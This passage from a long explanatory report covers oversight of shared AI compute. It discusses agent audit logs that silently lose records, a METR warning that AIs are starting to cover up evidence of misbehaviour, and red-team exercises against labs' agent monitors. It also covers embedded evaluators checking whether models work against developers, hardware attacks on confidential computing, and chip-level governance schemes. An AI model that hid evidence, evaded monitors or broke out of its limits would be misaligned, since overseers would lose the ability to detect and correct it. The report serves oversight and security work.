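| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Another 12 lines were damaged, and the program that read the log skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so the log would have looked complete to an auditor. Jing fixed the losses by making each program lock the file, write its record in one piece and wait until the disk had saved it. No records disappeared in five tests with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Counting damaged lines still required a separate check.

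These rates come from one program on one Windows machine, so they don't predict how much another system would lose. But the fault could easily affect a cluster where agents from three universities work at the same time, and a test with a single agent wouldn't reveal it. A hash chain or Merkle tree wouldn't reveal the loss either, because it protects only the records that arrive. Each agent could number its own records, so that a jump from 41 to 43 would show that one was missing.

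A large log can also slow searches. In Jing's log of 50,000 lines, finding the oldest record took 676 milliseconds. A faster search method cut this to 228 milliseconds, but the delay still grew with the log. Jing warns that an attacker could slow the system down by repeatedly asking about very old approvals.

An agent may also have a reason to interfere with the log. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, warns that AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and says companies should therefore treat their monitoring tools as critical to security. METR's *Updates* also describes two three-week exercises in 2026, in which testers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. The testers found several new vulnerabilities at each company.

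### Witnesses inside the laboratories

Much of what outsiders would like to know about AI companies is too confidential for a public log, so some companies now let outside assessors see it on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get "employee-like access" and publish its risk assessments. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks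 a redaction was justified.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for three of them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's own terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
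| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | How models work internally during training | Model internals |

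Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. The others are closer to witnesses. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits of their work.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a removal solely because a finding is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

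Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it has access to at least one. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with authority over the company will see all the findings.

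Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

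Under its terms, Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, but the terms don't specify who may end the pilot early. OpenAI and Anthropic both supply the devices the assessors work on, so either company could cut off their access in minutes, whatever the agreement allows.

Money can also make a witness dependent. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, except computing costs and the use of equipment and office space. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its embedded evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

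### What the assessors have disclosed

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is some evidence that its reviews aren't a formality. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared.

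In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which was broader than the categories announced in October. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers know what METR concluded and that evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

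A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't provide the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

METR could reduce this problem slightly by publishing a hash of the full report combined with a long, secret random number, which would prevent anyone from testing guesses about the report's contents. If a court or regulator later obtained the report and the number, it could check that nobody had changed the text since the hash was published. Until then, the public would still have to trust METR's reading of the evidence.

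### Detection without the power to stop

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, chiefly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

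Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic gave up any veto over publication. The change matters because a company has little to fear from a report it can suppress. But METR still can't halt a training run by publishing its findings. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners report to an authority that can penalise the bank, whereas METR reports to the public and to governments, which may not act.

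How much a witness helps depends on the kind of abuse. Syta and colleagues argue that witnesses deter attackers even if the witnesses check very little, because misuse is likely to be discovered quickly and a stolen key is less useful to somebody who needs secrecy. The prospect of losing the universities' contract might well deter the hosting firm's administrator from registering a false phone, but it wouldn't deter someone who had already decided to leave the firm. Detection also doesn't undo a leak. Once somebody has copied East's medical data, even a perfect log can only help establish who did it.

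A delay can give people time to act on what a witness reveals. Suppose a new phone can't approve anything until 24 hours after the witnesses have signed the entry that registers it. East's monitor would find the entry, and the officer could cancel the registration before anyone could use the phone to approve anything, so the witnesses wouldn't need a veto. But an officer who had really lost a phone couldn't approve an urgent repair for a day.

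Somebody also has to enforce the delay. A browser can reject an unlogged certificate because the certificate authority doesn't control the browser. On the cluster, the hosting firm both registers the phones and runs the control plane that would have to reject them. The administrator could install a version of the control plane that ignored the delay and didn't require the witnesses' signatures. East's monitor might detect that the signatures had stopped, but the new phone would already work.

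## Can a data centre's operator be denied the last word?

The administrator could replace the control plane because it is a program on a machine that the administrator runs. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, an essay by a developer of certificate software, explains the problem in terms of layers. An operating system can keep two programs apart because it runs beneath both. A customer can rely on such a boundary only by controlling the layer beneath it, and in a rented data centre the operator controls that layer.

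### What an administrator can reach at each layer

The lowest layer is the building, where a technician with a key to the hall can unplug a server, take out its disks or attach a device to its circuit board. In 2000, Scott Culp published the rule at Microsoft that if an attacker has unrestricted physical access to your computer, it isn't your computer any more.

Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that keeps working when the server is switched off. An administrator can use it remotely to restart the server, watch its screen, start it from a different disk or replace its firmware.

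The hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines for different customers, runs above the firmware. It allocates the machine's memory, so it can normally read and change all of that memory. An administrator can copy a running virtual machine, including any passwords and keys it is using.

The administrator also has subtler options. They can use the cluster scheduler to send East's job to a server they have already altered. They can also use the identity service to reset a researcher's password and log in as that researcher, so that the log shows the researcher's name.

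Any one of these layers is enough to read East's medical data, so protecting four of them and forgetting the fifth achieves little.

### Encrypting memory against the host

Confidential computing stops the hypervisor from reading what it hosts. The processor encrypts each protected virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never receives. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's newest is TDX. Intel's older SGX protects individual programs.

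AI work also needs protection on the GPU. Alibaba Cloud describes how its servers provide it with NVIDIA's chips. The protected virtual machine and the GPU agree on keys when they start, and only encrypted data crosses the connection between them. A firewall on the GPU stops other GPUs from reading its memory directly.

NVIDIA's release notes list this protection as generally available for the B200, a Blackwell chip, in a mode that gives each protected virtual machine one GPU. That would suit a small analysis of East's patient records. A training job on 64 GPUs would need either a different mode or 64 virtual machines that could verify one another.

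### East checks a server before sending a key

Encryption is of little use to East unless it knows that the firm has switched it on and is running the right software. Attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its hardware and software, provides evidence of this. Suppose East keeps its patient records encrypted on the cluster and the key on its own campus:

1. East prepares a disk image containing its analysis program and records the image's hash, called the reference measurement.
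2. The hosting firm starts the image in a protected virtual machine. The processor computes its own hash of what it has started.
3. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks East for the key to the records. East replies with a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The processor signs a report containing its hash, its firmware version, East's number and a fingerprint of the public key. The GPU signs a report about its own hardware and firmware.
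5. A program called a verifier checks that each signature leads back to the chip maker, that the maker hasn't withdrawn the chip's certificate, and that the measurements match the expected ones.
6. If everything matches, East encrypts the key to the records so that only the holder of the private key can open it, and sends it. If anything doesn't match, East sends nothing.

NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes this sequence for the company's reference design. Software inside the virtual machine collects the evidence, and a remote verifier releases the secret only if the evidence passes. East could run the verifier itself or use the manufacturers' services. In the arrangement Intel documents, Intel's service checks the processor, and NVIDIA's service checks the GPU against "golden measurements" that NVIDIA publishes.

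East's check doesn't depend on the firm's accounts. If the administrator resets a researcher's password or registers a false phone, East's key server is unaffected, provided the server doesn't use the firm's login system. If the administrator alters the analysis program to copy out the records, the program's hash changes and East withholds the key.

Attestation could also protect the delay on newly registered phones, but only for actions that need a secret the operator doesn't have. The universities could put the program that checks approvals inside a protected virtual machine and give it a key needed to open East's records. An administrator who installed a version without the delay wouldn't get the key. But cancelling North's job requires no key, so the administrator could still bypass the program and cancel it.

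### Chip makers, firmware and location

East now trusts the chip makers instead of the administrator. Anyone with a manufacturer's signing keys could produce a valid report for a chip that doesn't exist. NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, also runs the services that publish the reference measurements for judging it and report whether a certificate is still valid.

Outsiders can inspect little of the firmware. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how NVIDIA's system works from scattered documents and experiments, because only one component, the driver's kernel module, is open source. The researchers offer reasoned guesses about the parts they couldn't test. Large companies can inspect more. Valamehr (2026), in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, describes how Google and Intel work together on the security of TDX, but three universities are unlikely to get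 the same access.

Faults in this layer can give the operator back its old powers. Tom's Hardware reports that an attack called Fabricked gave a malicious host full access to memory protected by AMD's SEV-SNP and let it forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time in the researchers' tests and needed no physical access. *Mior* (September 2026) described a second, software-only attack on SEV-SNP with similar results. East can respond to such flaws by refusing to send keys to servers with outdated firmware, but only after someone has found the flaw and AMD has fixed it.

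Attestation also doesn't establish where a server is. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a customer could verify a genuine server and then unknowingly send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems included one that Meta uses for WhatsApp. East's sixth step could fail in the same way, even though the attestation report includes a fingerprint of the virtual machine's key.

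### Attacks from inside the building

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks on confidential computing that use cheap hardware attached to the server:

| Attack | Cost of hardware | Affected products | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | Intel and AMD: outside the protection they promise |
| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Intel: outside the protection it promises |
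| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with newer DDR5 memory; NVIDIA's GPU attestation | Intel and AMD: outside the protection they promise |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR5 memory | Researchers informed Intel and AMD before publication |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives the range of $50 to $1,000 for the first two. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) gives the DDRop figure, which covers parts but not assembly or research. SecurityWeek explains that TEE.fail affects NVIDIA's chips because their attestation relies on a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor.

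At these prices, access to the server is a much greater obstacle than money. DDRop requires control of the server's software and one brief visit to the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues list the people who might manage both: data-centre insiders, people who tamper with equipment during delivery, and authorities who compel an operator to let them in. SecurityWeek's report on Battering RAM gives much the same list.

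Intel and AMD have consistently excluded physical attacks from what they promise to protect against. Intel (2025) said it had described the limits of this memory encryption in 2021 and didn't plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that such attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for the same reason. AMD does sometimes fix problems outside its promise. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a flaw that also requires physical access.

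The companies' position is reasonable for a customer worried about other tenants or attackers who break in over the network, but it is much less useful to one who wants protection from the operator, because the operator has physical access to the machines.

Newer Intel processors have an optional mode with stronger memory protection. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers read other customers' memory only in TDX's default mode. In the stronger mode, an attacker could still make an altered virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. The attacker could then get East's records, because East would accept the false report and send the key.

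*Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* concludes that confidential computing in the cloud doesn't protect against a determined operator. Its author recommends using it only for narrow claims, such as which program signed a certificate, and keeping long-lived secrets on separate hardware that the cloud company doesn't own. The author is building a product based on this approach, but published attacks support the general conclusion.

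Confidential computing may still change who can read East's data at the hosting firm. Suppose the administrator works remotely and the technicians who enter the hall have no software rights. The administrator could read the data alone without confidential computing, but with it would need a technician's help to carry out an attack like DDRop. This is an improvement, but a small firm might employ one person to do both jobs, and a manager could order an administrator and a technician to cooperate.

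Intel advises customers to find out how well a platform is physically protected, and says a platform's owner can prove during attestation which machines it controls. East could therefore insist on servers in the hosting firm's own hall. This would help against diversion to a stranger's machine, but East would still have to trust the firm. Rules built into the chips would face the same difficulty. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, say such rules need protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states.

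### Customer keys and customer approval

Cloud companies also sell procedural controls on their own staff. A customer can let the provider hold the encryption key, manage a key that stays on the provider's equipment, or keep the key elsewhere and require the provider to request each use. Only the last option lets East refuse a request without the provider's help.

A key kept on East's campus protects stored files, but a program has to decrypt records before it can analyse them. On an ordinary virtual machine, the administrator could then copy both the records and the key from memory. Customer-held keys and confidential computing therefore work best together. East's refusal to release the key also has limited effect on a job already running, because the virtual machine has the key until it shuts down.

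With customer approval of staff access, an engineer who needs to see a customer's data must send a request, which the customer can grant for a limited time or refuse. Microsoft's version is called Customer Lockbox and Google Cloud's is called Access Approval. These schemes usually have exceptions for emergencies and legal demands. Suppose one of East's jobs keeps crashing and an engineer at the hosting firm asks for four hours' access. East's security officer could first check whether the logs alone would be enough.

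Multi-party approval requires a second person to agree before an administrator can do something drastic, such as deleting backups. Cloud services mostly offer it to protect customers from their own administrators or from someone who has stolen an administrator's password. It doesn't necessarily protect customers from the provider, which runs the service that collects the approvals.

Requiring approval for staff access has the same weakness, but it still prevents casual snooping and leaves a record. It can stop an administrator who is willing to break the rules only if the approval releases something the administrator lacks, such as East's key.

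### An operator who can read nothing can still stop everything

Confidential computing keeps the operator from reading the work (secrecy) or altering it (integrity). It doesn't ensure that the work can continue (availability), because the hypervisor still decides whether a virtual machine gets any processor time.

| Administrator's power over East's job | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential computing, if it works as designed |
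|---|---|---|
| Read records in memory | Yes | No |
| Alter the running program | Yes | No |
| See when the job runs and how much data it sends | Yes | Yes |
| Delay or cancel the job | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the encrypted records | Yes | Yes |
| Cut the power | Yes | Yes |

No cryptographic method can stop the firm from cutting the power to its data centre and ending the work there, but East can arrange for the work to continue elsewhere.

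Taking away the operator's power to stop a machine may not be desirable. If an agent broke out of its limits inside a protected virtual machine, the firm couldn't inspect the agent's memory to see what it was doing. Shutting down the machine might be the only protection North and West had left. The universities' problem is that the firm can use this power for any reason, at any time and without their agreement.

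### Microsoft's withdrawal from an Israeli unit

In September 2025, Microsoft ended some of its services to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defence. The Guardian had alleged on 6 August that the unit used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) reported the cutoff on 25 September.

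Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the company's reasons to employees in a message published as *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The review found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, and said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

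Smith said that Microsoft never opened the customer's content during the review and relied on its own records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. A provider can therefore decide to withdraw a service without reading the customer's content, and encryption wouldn't have prevented this cutoff. Smith also acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't see because of its privacy commitments. Commitments that protect honest customers can therefore also make it harder for a provider to discover abuse.

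The unit may have lost less than the announcement suggested. The Guardian, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, well before the cutoff. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to The Guardian's request for comment.

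No court or regulator made this decision. Smith wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to offer its customers. Many people will think Microsoft used its power well here. But it could use the same power against a customer with a lawful but unpopular project, who would have to rely on the company's judgment or a later lawsuit.

Governments can also cause a cutoff, as the Trump administration did when it blocked distribution of two Anthropic models in June 2026. A customer that had kept to its contract would have had no protection from such an order, and neither Anthropic nor the customer could have waived it.

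### What a contract can promise

*A Framework for Institutional AI Resilience*, an essay by an independent researcher, describes three tiers of control an organisation can have over its AI. Under genuine control, it can keep running its hardware, data and model without anyone's consent. Under conditional control, it runs a model on its own machines but under a licence someone else can revoke. Under dependent control, it uses a model over a network on the provider's terms. The essay grades an organisation by its weakest layer.

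The universities own their GPUs, but they use the provider's language model over the network, so the essay would grade them as dependent. That seems too strict as a measure of harm. If the provider closed their accounts, the scheduling agents would stop, but staff could run the queue by hand for a week. All the computing would stop if the hosting firm cut the power. The universities should therefore ask how long they could manage without each layer.

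The essay also notes that under OpenAI's services agreement, a customer's only remedy if the service gets materially worse is to leave on 30 days' notice. Either side gets 30 days to correct a breach before the other can terminate the agreement. But OpenAI may suspend a customer for any breach, including a breach of policies that OpenAI itself can change, so the customer can lose the service before those 30 days are up.

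Customers can download Meta's Llama 3.3 model, but its licence lets Meta terminate the agreement after a breach and requires the customer to then delete the model. If a customer keeps its copy, Meta can sue but can't turn the copy off, so the essay overstates Meta's power when it compares the licence to a kill switch. A university would probably obey the licence anyway, but it would at least have time to argue its case while the model kept running.

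Notice periods also have a downside for the public. If Microsoft had owed the Israeli unit 30 days' warning, the unit would have had 30 more days to use the services and move its data. A sensible contract might promise notice for commercial disputes and allow immediate suspension for serious harm, with a written reason and a quick independent review. No contract can promise notice where a government order forbids it.

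### What it would take to leave

A notice period helps only if the customer can move in that time. Suppose East has 200 terabytes of records and a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. At full speed, the transfer takes about 44 hours. A month's notice is plenty for that, but East could not complete the transfer if it were cut off without notice. It therefore needs an up-to-date encrypted copy outside the firm's hall before any dispute begins.

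The universities would also need a second provider to run the work, one that doesn't depend on the firm's building or login service. At an assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour, North's monthly €40,000 would buy 20,000 hours of outside computing, a sixth of the 120,000 that its agent may use on the cluster. That would keep North's most urgent projects going, and North should decide in advance which ones those are.

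Portable workloads are programs packaged so that they run on another provider's machines without much change. Confidential computing makes them harder to move, because East's verifier would have to accept a different processor, with different measurements and perhaps a different manufacturer's signature. If East has not set this up before the firm cuts it off, its own key server will refuse the new machines.

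For language models, *A Framework for Institutional AI Resilience* proposes sending every request through a gateway that the organisation runs, so that changing models means changing one setting. The organisation would then move simple, repetitive tasks to a model on its own hardware, at first sending each task to both models and comparing the answers. The essay concedes that the local model will often be worse, and its author is least sure about how long the move would take. The gateway also creates a new point of control, because whoever runs it can read or block every request. Each university would therefore probably want its own.

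Escrow means giving something to a neutral party, which releases it under agreed conditions. The universities could place the cluster's configuration, account lists and management passwords in escrow, for release if the firm went bankrupt or ignored the universities for two days. This would save a new operator weeks of work, but it wouldn't restart any machines that the firm kept behind a locked door. East shouldn't put its data key in the same escrow, because the escrow company could then read the records if it obtained a copy.

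### Taking the machines home

The universities own the GPUs, so they could remove them if the firm agreed to open the hall or a court ordered it to. They would then need somewhere to run them. The 512 GPUs draw about a kilowatt each, or more than half a megawatt in total before cooling, and few campuses have that much spare power.

The universities could instead prepare three smaller halls and keep about 170 GPUs on each campus. East could then analyse its medical records in a building that its own staff guard, and no single operator could stop more than a third of the cluster. But the universities would pay for three sets of staff and equipment. Jobs that need more than 170 closely connected GPUs would run slowly or not at all, because the links between campuses are much slower than those within one hall.

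Each university would also become an operator. When West's researchers borrowed machines on North's campus, North's administrator would have the same powers over their work that the hosting firm's administrator has now.

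## How can institutions that distrust each other govern the same chips?

If the universities moved their GPUs to three campuses, each would want to stop the others from unilaterally changing the rules for shared machines. Requiring all three to sign every change would prevent this, but one absent official could then delay an urgent repair. Threshold approval is a compromise in which an action needs valid signatures from at least k of n named parties. Governments that want to limit what their rivals do with AI chips face the same tradeoff, but the stakes are higher and they have less goodwill toward each other.

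### Splitting a key among three universities

Suppose the universities want a signing key that any two of them can use together but none can use alone. Adi Shamir explained how to divide such a key in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). His method works because two points determine a straight line, while a single point lies on many lines.

In this small example, the key is 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts:

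1. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 8, which gives the line f(x) = 5 + 8x.
2. North receives f(1) = 13, which leaves 2. East receives f(2) = 21, which leaves 10. West receives f(3) = 29, which leaves 7.
3. To recover the key, North and East combine their points. The slope is 10 − 2 = 8, so the line starts at 2 − 8 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11.

North's share alone reveals nothing about the key, because for each of the 11 possible keys, exactly one slope would have given North a 2. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't help a thief who had only that share. Real keys have more than 70 digits. To require three parties out of five, the scheme uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

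Secret sharing protects a key in storage but not in use. When North and East combine their shares, the complete key appears on one machine, and whoever runs that machine can keep a copy. The person who chose the line used to create the shares also knows the key.

### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signatures remove both weaknesses. In the example, the key always equals twice North's share minus East's. Suppose signing a message means multiplying its hash by the key, and the hash is 3. North sends 2 × 3 = 6, and East sends 10 × 3 = 30, which leaves 8. Anybody can combine these into 2 × 6 − 8 = 4. Signing with the key would have given the same result, since 5 × 3 = 15, which leaves 4. Neither university has sent its share to anyone, and nobody has assembled the key.

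With numbers this small, anyone could divide 6 by 3 to find North's share. Practical schemes replace the hash with a point on an elliptic curve, for which there is no publicly known practical way to undo the multiplication.

The universities also don't need a person to choose the line. Each university can pick a random line of its own and give every university, including itself, a point on it. Each then adds up its three points to get its share. The key is the sum of the three lines' starting values, and nobody knows that sum.

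A simpler option is to have the machine check two ordinary signatures. These show who signed, which is useful if the approval turns out to be a mistake. A combined signature usually doesn't show who signed, but a chip needs only one public key to check it.

### How many signatures to require

Suppose five parties share control and each can respond 95% of the time, independently of the others. All five can sign together only 77.4% of the time (0.95⁵).

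| Signatures required | Chance that enough parties can sign | Parties needed to abuse the power | Refusals needed to block an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Over 99.99% | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | Over 99.99% | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 77.4% | 5 | 1 |

Requiring three signatures instead of five almost eliminates delays from absent parties, but abuse then takes three parties instead of five.

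These percentages change if failures aren't independent. If the five parties always went offline together, perhaps because they used the same login company, either rule would work 95% of the time, compared with 77.4% for unanimity and 99.9% for three of five when failures are independent. If shared outages account for only two of each party's five percentage points of downtime, the three-of-five rule works 98% of the time, so it fails about 17 times as often as it would if failures were independent.

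Shared weaknesses also make abuse easier. If each of the five parties independently has a 1% chance of having its key stolen in a given year, the chance that at least three keys are stolen that year is about one in 100,000. But if all five keep their keys in the same product, one flaw could expose them all. Similarly, a government that can give orders to three of the parties can obtain three signatures, even if each party holds its own key.

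### A rule checker sealed in with the chip

Threshold signatures give no protection if the operator can replace the program that checks for them, as the hosting firm's administrator could. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the checker in with the chip so that the operator can't replace it. The design, called flexHEG, has two main parts.

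The first is a guarantee processor, a small computer that sits between the AI chip and everything else. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction and encrypt whatever leaves. Guarantee processors on many chips could together certify that a developer trained a model with less than a stated amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount. They could also enforce a limit by blocking any operation that would exceed it. The design would be open source so rival states could inspect it.

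The second part is a tamper-resistant enclosure around both processors and their memory. If it detects an intrusion, it erases their secrets, including the key that signs the chip's statements. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. The tamper response runs on separate circuits so nobody can trigger it remotely. Current confidential-computing chips have no comparable enclosure, which is one reason cheap hardware attacks on them succeed.

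A guarantee processor can't predict how someone will use a result, such as whether they will fix a security flaw or exploit it. A developer could also get around a size limit by dividing a system into several smaller networks, though Petrie and colleagues expect the divided system to perform worse. They are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but say early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules.

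### Off-switches that work by expiry

Petrie and colleagues conclude that a remote off-switch for a chip is reliable only if it works by expiry, because the chip's owner controls what reaches it and could block a government's stop signal. The chip would run only while it had a current operating licence, a signed message with an end date, and would stop if no new one arrived. This is a lease, like the short-lived credentials that agents use.

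Expiry depends on an accurate clock, since an owner who could slow the clock could make a three-month licence last for years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore lists a reliable clock as a requirement for the guarantee processor.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one proposal in which a chip with an expired licence keeps running, but at 1% of its normal performance. Another proposal puts thousands of small security blocks on the chip, each of which disables a piece of essential circuitry when its allowance runs out. Ten thousand of these blocks would take up less than 1% of Nvidia's H100. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but the blocks would have no protective enclosure.

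### Who would have to sign

Whoever issued the licences or wrote the rules could control every chip that depended on them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how states could divide this power. Major states or groups of states would serve as approvers, and the manufacturer would put their public keys into each guarantee processor. The paper discusses many variations, and the table applies one combination of them to five approvers.

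| Decision | Signatures needed | Refusals needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a new rule | 5 | 1 |
| Extend the current rules | 3 | 3 |
| Let a chip run | 1 | 5 |
| Do baseline computing | 0 | Nobody can block it |

Each set of rules would expire, for example after three months, so that chip owners had to install the next one. The first versions might last only a month, so that engineers could fix mistakes quickly. If the approvers couldn't agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones. A licence from any one approver would be enough to run a chip, so the approvers would all have to agree to disable it.

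Baseline computing is work that a chip would always allow, even if its rules had expired and it had no licence. It might cover any program on a small cluster with a slow outside connection, or models that authorities had approved as safe. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. It would be hard to design, because nobody could reliably correct a mistake in it later.

Actions require fewer signatures when refusing them would do more harm. Blocking a new rule keeps the existing rules in place, but refusing a licence could shut down a hospital's computers.

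### One hostile approver

A single hostile approver could veto every new rule, but it couldn't shut down anyone else's chips, because the other four could extend the existing rules and issue licences without it.

Majority extension matters most if the hostile approver has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. If extensions required every signature, it could refuse to sign and wait for its rivals' chips to lock down while its own kept running. Majority extension prevents this, but the approver could still veto the update that would fix the flaw, leaving its rivals bound by rules it had escaped. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this possibility alone might lead important states to reject binding rules.

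The hostile approver could also license chips that the other four believed were smuggled or misused, because the rule that protects users from arbitrary cutoffs makes justified cutoffs equally difficult.

### A colluding majority

Three colluding approvers couldn't adopt a new rule, but they could refuse to extend the current ones. The other two wouldn't have enough signatures to extend the rules themselves, so every chip would lock down on the expiry date unless those two gave in. The colluders' chips would lock down too, so carrying out the threat would also hurt them. If there were only three approvers, two could make the same threat. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this power as a way to make the other approvers share AI's benefits or accept stricter safety rules. The threat would be weaker if baseline computing covered most everyday uses.

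The three could also cheat by secretly extending the old rule for their own data centres after all five have signed a stricter one. The chips there couldn't detect that a newer rule existed. Requiring chips to attest which version they are running would help, but an owner could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that it can't approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research.

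### An emergency

Suppose two weeks into a three-month term, new evidence shows that a training method produces models that can help people make biological weapons. Four approvers want to ban the method immediately, but the fifth wants more evidence.

The four can't adopt the ban, and withholding licences won't work because the fifth can issue them to anyone. They can let the current rules expire, but that would take about 11 more weeks and would also stop all other work above the baseline. Each could order an immediate halt within its own borders, but the fifth could carry on.

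Shorter terms would reduce the wait but require more renewals. With weekly terms and only one attempt at each renewal, renewal under a three-of-five rule would fail at least once in about 6% of years, even if the parties never disagreed. With three-month terms, that would happen in about 0.5% of years.

### Votes or vetoes

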